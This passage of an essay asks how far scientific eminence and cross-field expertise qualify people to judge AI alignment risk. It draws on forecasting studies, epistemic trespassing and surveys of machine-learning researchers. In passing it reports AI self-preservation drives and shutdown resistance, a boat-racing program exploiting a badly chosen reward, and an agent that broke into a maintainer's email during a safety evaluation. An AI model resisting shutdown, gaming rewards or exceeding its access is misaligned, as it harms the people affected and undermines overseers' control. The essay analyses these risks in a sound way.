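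Burgman and colleagues fairly conclude that status is a poor guide to performance, but their results don't show that it is worthless. Nine of their twelve correlations between status and error are negative, meaning that higher-status experts made smaller errors. With 13 to 25 people in each workshop, only a fairly strong relationship could have reached significance. Pooling the six workshops gives a correlation of a little under 0.2 in favour of status in each round, just short of the usual threshold for significance. If that is real, status accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

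Other studies mostly find a weak link between eminence and accuracy, or none. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics to forecast how well 15 ways of motivating people would work on a tedious task. Neither citations nor academic rank correlated with accuracy, while the average of the experts' forecasts beat 96% of the individual ones. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested 76 people on questions about the Great Barrier Reef and found that title, age and affiliation made no clear difference to accuracy.

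Eminence was a better guide to accuracy in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017). Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman asked cancer researchers whether repeats of published experiments would get the original results. Researchers with a higher h-index were somewhat more accurate (an h-index of 20 means having 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). But all five repeats with known results had failed, so anyone inclined to be pessimistic scored well. The eminent researchers may have been better at telling good experiments from bad ones, or just more sceptical in general.

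In *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010) tested whether eminent scientists' conclusions last longer. Liver specialists judged the main conclusions of 474 old articles on hepatitis and cirrhosis without knowing who wrote them. First authors had a median h-index of 28 where the conclusion still held and 19 where it was false or obsolete. The difference largely disappeared in the main analysis, which adjusted for other features of the authors and articles. A link did appear when the researchers used each author's estimated h-index at the time of publication, but they calculated that estimate backwards from the 2010 figure. Being right can bring a scientist citations later, so even a solid link of this kind wouldn't show that eminence came first.

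### Fame in Tetlock's study

The best-known evidence is about fame in the media, which differs from eminence among colleagues. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. The study took 20 years and ended in 2003, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, and included 82,361 questions, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

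Tetlock found that the more famous experts were less accurate. He also found that style of thinking mattered a great deal, so an article quoted by Marquette University Law School goes too far in calling fame the only consistent predictor of accuracy. Borrowing Isaiah Berlin's terms, he distinguished hedgehogs, who fit everything into one big idea, from foxes, who draw on many small ones. Foxes were more accurate but got less attention. In *Expert Political Judgment*, he reports that experts who framed arguments as "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). These correlations are moderate, and he thinks the causes run both ways, since overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention.

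Hedgehogs also made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions, which fits the selection argument. Tetlock's example is Winston Churchill, who saw very early how dangerous Nazi Germany was. Churchill was just as adamant that India should not govern itself, and once compared Gandhi to Hitler. In Tetlock's view, both judgments came from seeing the world in terms of threats to the British Empire, but people mostly remember the one about Germany.

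Optimistic and pessimistic experts were both overconfident. Tetlock's *The problem with punditry* reports that "boomsters" gave rosy ten-year scenarios a 65% chance and 15% of them came true, while "doomsters" gave bleak ones a 70% chance and 12% came true.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock left out questions experts would have found too easy, so the results don't apply where a field has reached a solid consensus. That is a good defence of experts in general, but it doesn't help with alignment, where there is no such consensus. A more serious limit is that Tetlock studied political forecasters, and television producers choose guests differently from how prize committees choose laureates. His results bear most directly on which scientists' opinions reach the public. Journalists had more reason to print LeCun's "zero concerns" or Hinton's warning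 that AI may exterminate mankind than a colleague's long, heavily qualified answer.

Even so, Tetlock writes in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book, that good judgment is inversely related to a quality that science prizes, the tenacity to reduce complicated appearances to something simple. His forecasting data can't establish this for physicists or computer scientists, but we would expect it if scientific prizes reward people for persisting with uncertain ideas.

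### What eminence still has going for it

Eminence is still evidence of ability. Hardly anyone makes a landmark discovery without being very able, and the weak correlations that do turn up mostly favour high-status scientists. This is a good reason to listen to Hinton's argument before a stranger's, but a much weaker reason to prefer his conclusion once both arguments are available.

Eminent scientists may also know things that others don't. They hear about results before publication, and Bengio knew his own mathematics before anyone else could read it. In Tetlock's study, access to classified information made virtually no difference to accuracy, though a secret memo about a foreign government may be less informative than an unpublished experiment. But this kind of access depends more on a scientist's job than on their prizes. Leike, who works at Anthropic, presumably sees more of its unreleased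 work than Hinton does.

Having a reputation to lose should make famous people careful only if mistakes damage it, and Tetlock found that experts who claimed too much rarely suffered for it. A forecast about the next thirty years is especially safe for the person making it. Hinton gave up his position at Google to speak freely, which is good evidence that he means what he says, though not that he is right.

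Better evidence would come from asking scientists of very different standing the same questions about AI systems, choosing questions that will be settled within a year or two. The questions could ask whether a given training method will stop a model from misreporting its work, or how often the next models will recognise that they are being tested. The organisers would have to choose their measure of eminence beforehand and record how much each participant already knew about alignment. They would also need a mix of good and bad outcomes, so that no one could score well just by being optimistic or pessimistic. If the more eminent scientists did better than equally knowledgeable colleagues, their standing would deserve some weight of its own. The study would need about 200 participants to detect a correlation of 0.2 reliably, more than the 123 that Burgman and colleagues had.

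## Whether expertise carries over to another field

A study like that would compare scientists who all know something about alignment. But Hawking was a cosmologist, Pinker is a psychologist of language, and even Hinton and LeCun did their prize-winning work on a different problem. Anyone who trusts them on alignment is counting on transfer, the use of skill or knowledge gained in one field to answer questions in another. Larrick and Feiler found that top performance carries over little, but their finding is too coarse to settle the matter, because research takes many skills and some carry over much better than others.

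### What carried over in experiments

In a 1983 study, Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked people how they would increase production if they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of poor harvests. The participants were political scientists who studied the Soviet Union, political scientists who studied other places such as Latin America, chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

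*The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) reports that political scientists, whether or not they specialized in the Soviet Union, spent a lot of time working out what the problem was and then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists, like the undergraduates, spent little time on the problem itself and proposed many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists supported their proposals with long chains of argument.

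Professors of chemistry did no better than students. But these measures describe the form of the answers, and nobody could test the policies, so we don't know whose proposals would have worked better. Schunn and Anderson also point out that the chemists may have had the right skills but lacked the knowledge to use them. It's hard to make a long argument about collective farms without knowing how they work.

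Schraagen (1993) chose a problem closer to ordinary research. He asked psychologists to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and a house brand. Professors who had never worked on taste were as systematic as those who had, and both were more systematic than graduate students and undergraduates. But specialists rated the outsiders' designs much worse, because the designs were logical but would probably have failed for practical reasons.

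Schunn and Anderson ran the most detailed of these experiments. They recruited four professors who studied memory, six who studied social or developmental psychology, and 30 undergraduates. The two groups of professors had published similar numbers of journal articles (41 and 36 on average), but the memory researchers averaged 20 publications on memory, compared with 1.5 for the others.

Participants had up to 40 minutes to test two theories of the spacing effect, the finding that people remember things better when they spread their study sessions out. Under the first theory, memories are tied to the context in which people form them, so spaced sessions tie a memory to more varied contexts, and one of these is more likely to resemble the test. Under the second, people forget an item more slowly if it has been appearing at long intervals. Participants designed experiments on a computer by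 setting six variables, such as the gap between sessions and the type of memory test. They predicted the results, saw the simulated results, and could then design another experiment. In the simulation, changing the context between study sessions made no difference, so the context theory was wrong.

| | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Students with higher maths scores | Students with lower maths scores |
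|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Broke general rules for choosing values (average rate) | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Ran an experiment whose results were all very high or all very low | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
| Drew correct conclusions about single variables | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |

The first two rows show general skills of experimental design, in which the other psychologists matched the memory researchers. Across ten such skills, the two groups of professors were almost level and far ahead of the students. Students with higher maths scores did only slightly better than other students, so the professors' lead probably came more from training than from general ability. The third row shows a skill that depends on knowing how hard a given memory test will be. Across three such skills, the other psychologists did no better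 than the students. The differences in the third row alone are small, since 17% of six people is one person.

All four memory researchers concluded that the context theory was wrong. Far fewer of the other participants did, even though the six professors from other areas had tested the theory with well-designed experiments. These professors' training helped them investigate the question properly but didn't reliably lead them to the right answer.

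To predict which skills would carry over, Schunn and Anderson wrote each one as an if-then rule. "If you have several values to choose from, pick ones that are far apart" works in any science. "If a value will produce very high or very low scores, avoid it" is also sound, but people can follow it only if they know which values do that. The need for such knowledge would also explain why the chemists looked so unskilled on Soviet farming.

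The sample was only ten professors, so finding no difference between a group of four and a group of six is weak evidence that the groups were equal. Social psychology and memory research are also much closer to each other than cosmology is to AI. Researchers in the two psychology fields read different journals, but they often work in the same building.

### Epistemic trespassing

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) defines trespassers as people who are competent in one field and pass judgment in another where they are not. Ballantyne thinks they can investigate the other field's questions but objects to their holding confident opinions about them. He defines expertise as having enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser can lack either or both. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, whose work on vitamin C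 took him from chemistry into medicine.

Ballantyne argues that experts who recognise that they lack another field's evidence or skills have a reason to lower their confidence, unless they have a good defence. He considers three:

- The other field has nothing relevant to offer. This works against astrology, but outsiders are badly placed to tell which fields are worthless.
- Their own field's evidence already settles the question. If so, it is odd that well-informed people are still arguing about it.
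- Their own skills transfer to the new field.

The last defence is the one a famous scientist is most likely to use, and the evidence for it is mixed. In a 1991 study by Samuel Wineburg, which Ballantyne describes, historians and high school students tried to work out what happened at the Battle of Lexington from conflicting documents. Historians who didn't specialise in America still did better than the students, because they asked who had written each document and why. The specialists in American history did best. The results of the psychology experiments were much the same.

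Skills can also fail to transfer even between similar tasks. Children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn on the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper in a classroom. And sometimes people apply a skill where they shouldn't. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number. One child explained that the problem was easy because you only had to add. Physicists who fit an equation to an unfamiliar curve could be making a more sophisticated version of the same mistake.

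Ballantyne gives two general reasons to doubt that expertise carries over. Experts have no track record in a new field, and success in their own doesn't replace one. General strategies such as considering alternative explanations also need background knowledge, since you can't consider an explanation you have never heard of. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (2018), Ballantyne and Dunning add that transfer becomes less likely the further people move from their own field. Even when the skills do transfer, the expert lacks the other field's evidence.

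Experts who judge questions outside their field often don't notice what they are missing. Ballantyne explains this by the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend to overrate their performance because they lack the knowledge to recognise their mistakes. Dunning and Kruger's original experiments tested students on skills such as grammar and logic, so they make it plausible that the effect extends to Nobel laureates but don't show that it does. Plato's *Apology* offers an older explanation, in which Socrates meets craftsmen whose success in their craft has convinced them that they are also wise about other important matters. A laureate whom journalists often ask about subjects outside their field has more reason than most to make the same mistake.

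Some trespassing is unavoidable, because many questions belong to more than one field. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions, and he suspects that most important questions are of this kind. His examples include whether people have free will and what caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Answering the second requires evidence from palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, and hardly anyone is an expert in all four.

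He sees a few ways to deal with them. One is to learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists announced that free will was an illusion. Experts can also make only conditional claims, such as "if the neuroscientists are right about this, then that follows". These are especially useful to listeners because they show where the speaker's own knowledge stops. Or experts can work with people from the other field who will tell them when an answer sounds wrong.

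### Objections and disclaimers

Ballantyne's principle applies to experts who recognise that they are trespassing. DiPaolo (2022) objects that a good account should also explain what is wrong when they don't recognise it. This is a serious gap, since Pauling and the other well-known trespassers seem not to have realised that they lacked the relevant expertise. DiPaolo also thinks the explanation should involve the trespasser's expertise in their own field. Lack of evidence can't be the whole explanation, because laypeople who make confident claims about cancer lack evidence too.

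One difference is that people believe the expert, so Mikkel Gerken concentrates on what trespassers say in public. He imagines a meteorologist who studies the composition of the atmosphere and goes on local television to talk about global warming. The interviewer asks about its effects on marine life, and she answers. According to Satta's *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022), Gerken's rule is that experts in this position should make clear that they aren't speaking as experts whenever the audience could reasonably think they were.

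It takes scientists very little effort to say when they are speaking outside their field, and doing so would deal with much of the problem, because audiences find it hard to see where a scientist's expertise ends. In *Advocacy*, a set of interviews with 47 climate scientists, one complained about colleagues who go beyond their expertise without saying so. But several of the scientists found it hard to say where expertise ends, so a scientist may leave out the disclaimer in good faith.

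Satta thinks disclaimers are too weak for a courtroom, and cites the case of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV. In 1988 Weeks spat in a guard's face, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Saliva doesn't transmit HIV, but two of the prosecution's "experts on HIV", a psychologist with no medical training and an orthopaedic surgeon who had read up on AIDS by herself, testified that it could. A professor who ran a research programme on HIV infections testified that it couldn't. The jury convicted Weeks, and the appeals court upheld the verdict because the jurors had chosen to believe the other witnesses. Satta argues that a disclaimer would not have been enough, since jurors remember that someone was an expert witness more easily than they remember which answers came with a warning. Newspaper readers have the same difficulty, and headlines rarely have room for the warning.

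In *Mind the guardrails*, Neil Levy and Varley are more forgiving. They argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit, but that to be justified, trespassers also need a good sense of when to defer and to whom. By this standard, it matters most whether a physicist who comments on AI has taken the existing debate seriously. A reader can partly check this by seeing whether the physicist answers the arguments that specialists consider strongest.

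### Michael Levitt on COVID-19

Michael Levitt, a biophysicist at Stanford, shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computer models of complex chemical systems. In February 2020, after analysing the daily counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, he predicted that China would end up with about 80,000 confirmed cases and 3,250 deaths. By mid-March it had counted 80,298 cases and 3,245 deaths, and newspapers around the world began to ask him what would happen next.

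In March he said he would be surprised if more than ten people died of COVID-19 in Israel. More than 3,000 had died there by the end of the year. On 25 July he wrote on Twitter that COVID-19 in the United States would be "done in 4 weeks" with fewer than 170,000 reported deaths. By "done" he meant that deaths from all causes would be back to normal, but they stayed above normal for the rest of the year. About 146,000 Americans had already died when he wrote this, so he was predicting fewer than 24,000 more deaths. About 200,000 more Americans died by the end of December.

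Levitt had noticed a real regularity. In many outbreaks the growth rate falls by a roughly constant fraction each day. If the total is X today, the daily growth rate (measured on a logarithmic scale) is g, and this rate shrinks by a fraction d every day, then all the future growth adds up to g + g(1 − d) + g(1 − d)² + …, which equals g/d. The final total is therefore

X × e^(g/d)

Suppose total deaths are growing at a rate of 0.10 a day. If that rate shrinks by 5% a day, the final total is e² (about 7) times today's, but if it shrinks by 2.5% a day, the final total is e⁴ (about 55) times today's. A modest change in people's behavior can therefore change the answer greatly, and if the growth rate stops falling, the formula doesn't apply.

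China kept very strict controls in place, and its curve stayed flat. Elsewhere, people started meeting again while most of them could still catch the virus, and new waves began. Any epidemiologist knows that an epidemic can return once people relax, but a smoothly flattening curve doesn't show it. Levitt had ample mathematical skill, so this looks like Schraagen's result on a larger scale, where a logical design failed because it missed something specialists know.

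To judge him fairly, we also need to know how the specialists did. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey of 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople. Participants answered four questions about the rest of the year, giving a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth. The paper also compares the experts with the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test. The first four rows below give the median guess.

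| | Experts | Most numerate laypeople | All laypeople | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 6.4 million (estimate) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.55 (estimate) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 (estimate) |
| Average number of ranges, out of four, that contained the outcome | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3 if well calibrated |

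The experts did better on every question, though they also badly underestimated the number of deaths. Their lead was smallest on the deaths question, which required forecasting how the epidemic would develop. It was much larger on the fatality rates, and Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may simply have known the preliminary estimates. If so, a good part of their advantage came from having the field's evidence, which a trespasser lacks.

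Levitt's Israeli forecast was too low by a factor of more than 300, while the British experts' typical guess for deaths was too low by a factor of 2.5. The comparison is loose, because the countries differed and Levitt spoke a few weeks earlier, when specialists were also doing badly. In mid-March, 18 American disease modellers gave their lowest and highest estimates for the number of reported US cases on 29 March. The true number, about 139,000, exceeded the highest estimates of 15 of the 18. Levitt's July tweet is harder to excuse, since by then everyone had four more months of data.

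Recchia and colleagues mention that practised amateurs on the forecasting site Metaculus appear to have beaten disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. The experts came closer on US deaths in 2020. In early May their median forecast for the year was 256,000 and the site's was 197,000, while the final count was 379,705. Unlike Levitt, these amateurs forecast regularly and find out how they did.

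In 2020 the public wanted scientists not only to forecast deaths but also to say whether to close schools and businesses, a question that takes expertise from several fields to answer. The virologists were trespassing on that question too. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that someone who can assess claims about how viruses evolve will typically lack the competence to judge whether a lockdown's benefits outweigh its costs.

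### Hinton on radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in autumn 2016, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it was completely obvious that deep neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The five-year mark passed in 2021 and the ten-year mark in autumn 2026. In 2025, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology, and radiologists were among the best-paid doctors in the country. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. By 2025 the US regulator had also approved more than 700 AI tools for radiology, so hospitals hadn't ignored the technology.

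Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This correction is reasonable, but it changes the claim considerably. In 2016 few people were better qualified to judge whether a neural network could read a scan, which is a question about machine learning. His advice that hospitals stop training radiologists also depended on what else radiologists do, who is liable for a missed tumour, and whether cheaper scans lead doctors to order more of them. He knew far less about those things, and he gave the advice with the same confidence.

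An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so hospitals that followed the advice and stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have run short of them from about 2021, when demand for scans was still growing. It would have been safer to say only that the technology was improving quickly.

Hinton's views on alignment can be divided in a similar way. His claim that training on people's ratings doesn't guarantee anything about a system's goals is about neural networks. His estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within thirty years also depends on what companies and governments do, and the radiology forecast is a reason to give that estimate less weight than the claim about training. But one bad forecast is weak evidence of a person's accuracy, so it isn't a reason to dismiss either view.

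### When the outsider was right

The extinction of the dinosaurs, Ballantyne's example of a hybridized question, is also a famous case of a trespasser succeeding. Luis Alvarez had received the 1968 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on subatomic particles. In the late 1970s his son Walter, a geologist, showed him a thin layer of clay from Gubbio in Italy that had formed at the time of the extinction, and wanted to know how long it had taken to form.

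Luis suggested measuring the layer's iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust that arrives slowly and steadily in dust from space. A layer that had taken longer to form should contain more of it. With the nuclear chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, they found about 30 times the normal level, far too much for a steady fall of dust to explain. In 1980 the four of them proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had hit the Earth and caused the extinction. Many palaeontologists rejected this because they read the fossils as evidence of a gradual decline. Luis told the *New York Times* in 1988 that palaeontologists were "more like stamp collectors" than good scientists. In 1991, three years after he died, researchers identified a buried crater in Mexico of about the right age and size, and most specialists now accept that the impact was the main cause.

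Alvarez was working outside his field, but he contributed a measurement that palaeontologists could not easily have made themselves, other laboratories could repeat it, and his team included a geologist from the start. Levitt also brought a technique from outside, but his forecasts relied on an assumption about how people would behave that his technique couldn't test. A physicist would be in a position like Alvarez's if they found a new way to measure what an AI system has learned, but closer to Levitt's if they announced that alignment will be easy.

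These cases don't show how often outsiders are wrong, because I chose them for being well known. Pauling, Levitt and Hinton were wrong and Alvarez was right, but we can't conclude that outsiders are wrong three times out of four. As with the Nobel disease, we would also need the cases that nobody remembers and a matching figure for insiders.

Suppose famous scientists make 1,000 forecasts outside their fields and 1,000 inside, and 30% of each turn out wrong. Suppose also that people remember 5% of the errors outside the field, because a laureate's embarrassing mistake makes a good story, but only 1% of the errors inside it.

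| | Outside their field | Inside their field |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong forecasts | 300 | 300 |
| Errors that people remember | 15 | 3 |

A collection of the remembered errors would contain five times as many from outside the scientists' fields as from inside, even though the scientists were equally accurate in both. Selective memory can also make outsiders look more reliable than they are. Histories of science often describe the lone outsider whom the establishment mocked and who turned out to be right, but they say little about the many who were mocked and turned out to be wrong.

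Recchia and colleagues avoided this problem by asking everyone the same questions before anyone knew the answers. But their 140 experts included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians and only 19 epidemiologists (some belonged to more than one group), and the researchers published a single set of results for all of them. Separate results would have shown how the statisticians' accuracy compared with the epidemiologists'.

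## Who counts as an expert on alignment

When journalists report what "AI experts" think about alignment, they group different specialists together. Some teach computers to read medical scans, others prove theorems about learning, and a small number study how to align systems more capable than people. All of them know a lot about AI, but whether that makes them experts on alignment depends on how much a researcher learns about alignment from ordinary machine learning.

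### How much machine-learning researchers know

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 111 (about 10%) took part in the study. Two-thirds of the participants were academics and a sixth worked in industry. About 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study, and the published averages for this group could only have come from seven people.

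Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas from alignment research. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Hinton relies on it when he argues that a capable AI will try to keep running. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

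| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew a little | Knew a fair amount or knew it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew a fair amount about instrumental convergence or knew it well. Another 16% knew a little, and some of the remaining 63% had at least heard the name. The statement in the paper's abstract that only 21% had heard of it is therefore wrong.

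People can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% knew at most the name of empirical risk minimization, the textbook term for choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data, which machine-learning researchers do all the time. Some respondents may have known about instrumental convergence without the name, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Still, a third of respondents knew at most the name of the alignment problem, so a career in machine learning doesn't guarantee any knowledge of it.

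Field found that beliefs fell into two clusters. In the "controllable tool" view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives of their own and researchers should worry about catastrophe. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

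| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The three groups nearly agree on whether such drives will emerge. They disagree much more about whether people could simply turn the system off. This suggests that the dispute is mainly about control, but only tentatively, because there were just seven safety researchers. The clusters are patterns in the answers, not two separate camps of people. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that these risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

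### Does unfamiliarity explain the calm?

Respondents who knew the alignment literature were more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. The safety researchers account for part of this gap. Their average agreement score was so low that none of the seven can have agreed. If all seven knew scalable oversight, a little over 20% of the other respondents who knew it agreed. That is still well below 41%, but it represents only three or four people. Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

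Field suggests that some researchers are calm because they haven't encountered the arguments, but the causation could just as well run the other way. A researcher who hears the basic idea of instrumental convergence and finds it weak has no reason to read twenty papers about it, just as few astronomers could define astrologers' terms. Field measured knowledge and concern at the same time, so the correlation doesn't show which came first.

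In an experiment in the same survey, each participant read a short passage chosen at random from four. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention human-level AI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. If researchers were calm only because they hadn't heard the argument, we might expect a larger change, though a few minutes of reading doesn't teach much. A better experiment would give a random half of a group of researchers a proper course on alignment and survey the whole group again a year later.

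The closest study to this so far, which had no comparison group, is a set of interviews that Vael Gates held in February and March 2022 with 97 machine-learning researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 called the first argument valid, and 30 of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment. Five or six months later, 51% reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Many researchers therefore find the argument reasonable once they hear it, which counts against the idea that only people who know the literature well accept it.

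Some researchers who rejected the first argument thought developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work or catch faults in testing before release. Others said that nobody would choose an objective with such bad consequences, that people have alignment problems with one another too, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. The most common replies to the argument about shutdown were that developers would design the objective differently or that humans and other AIs would keep watch. Seventeen researchers said they worried more about people misusing AI.

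Some of these replies look weaker now than they did in 2022. OpenAI's researchers unintentionally chose a bad objective for their boat-racing program. Testing before release helps only if the test itself is safe, and the agent that broke into a GitHub maintainer's email did so during a safety evaluation. The reply that alignment needn't be perfect is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows how close to perfect it needs to be.

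The answers also varied by specialty. About 30% of the researchers in reinforcement learning, who train systems by rewarding them, never accepted the first argument, compared with 57% in computer vision and 58% in language processing. Perhaps people who have watched systems exploit a badly chosen reward find it easier to believe that stronger systems will too. But each group had fewer than 20 people, and one person did most of the categorizing of answers, which nobody else fully checked.

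### The largest survey on the question

Gates's interviewees who accepted both arguments had noticeably higher h-indices than those who didn't, which might suggest that eminent researchers take alignment more seriously. A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), gives little support to that idea. It surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and they gave their answers in October 2023.

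About half of them read a summary of an argument by Russell. He argues that because human values are hard to write down, the goal people give an AI will probably leave something out, and the system will push whatever the goal omits to an extreme if doing so helps even slightly. For example, if an AI runs a factory with output as its only goal, and each extra tonne of pollution allows one more unit of output, it will pollute as much as it physically can. Russell's argument also relies on instrumental convergence.

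AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 54% of respondents called alignment a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, while 13% thought it easier. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems, while 39% thought it equally valuable and 30% less valuable. Some may have felt there was plenty of time, since respondents as a whole expected human-level AI to be decades away.

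These answers are the closest thing to a vote by machine-learning researchers on how hard alignment is, and a majority said it is harder than other problems in AI. That is a weak claim, though. We can't tell from it whether alignment is closer in difficulty to the steam engine or to the Apollo program, and other AI problems that looked hard in 2023 have since turned out to be easy.

The survey also covered how likely human-level AI is to lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

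| Respondents | Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.8% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| At least 10 years in their field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in their field | 48.0% |

Highly cited researchers were about as alarmed as others, and researchers with long experience were slightly less alarmed. Someone who trusted only the most cited researchers would find them divided in nearly the same proportions as everyone else.

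Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that somebody will build an AI better than people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

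His complaint about that assumption applies to the question behind the table above, but not to a separate question about how likely future AI advances are to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. That question's median answer was also 5%. His doubt that the estimates reflect careful analysis is harder to rebut. Another random group estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting specifically from humans' inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so careful estimates for it shouldn't be double those for all the ways combined.

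Critics have also suggested that worried people were more likely to take part. Grace (2025) replies in *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that respondents who had hardly ever thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the result, but it also means that much of the result comes from people who had hardly thought about the question. The result is therefore better evidence of the field's mood than of the risk.

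In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues instead asked 4,260 researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. The survey ran in summer 2024, and 3,718 researchers answered this question. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. People can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about malicious use, so the two surveys are compatible. But alignment is evidently not most researchers' main worry. A listener should therefore check whether a machine-learning researcher has worked on alignment or has only been asked about it.

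Grace wrote in October 2025 that results from a 2024 survey were coming soon. The answers from 2023 predate the recent incidents with AI agents, and researchers may well answer differently now.

### What different fields contribute

The difficulty of alignment is what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, one that belongs to several fields. Machine-learning researchers know how training works and can run experiments. This expertise tends to go with an engineering approach, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, quoted by Field, contrasts with a philosophical one. The engineering approach starts from current systems and looks for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. The philosophical approach considers very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that would be implausible today. Engineers are less likely to worry about imaginary problems, but they can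 miss a problem that appears only once systems are more capable than their overseers.

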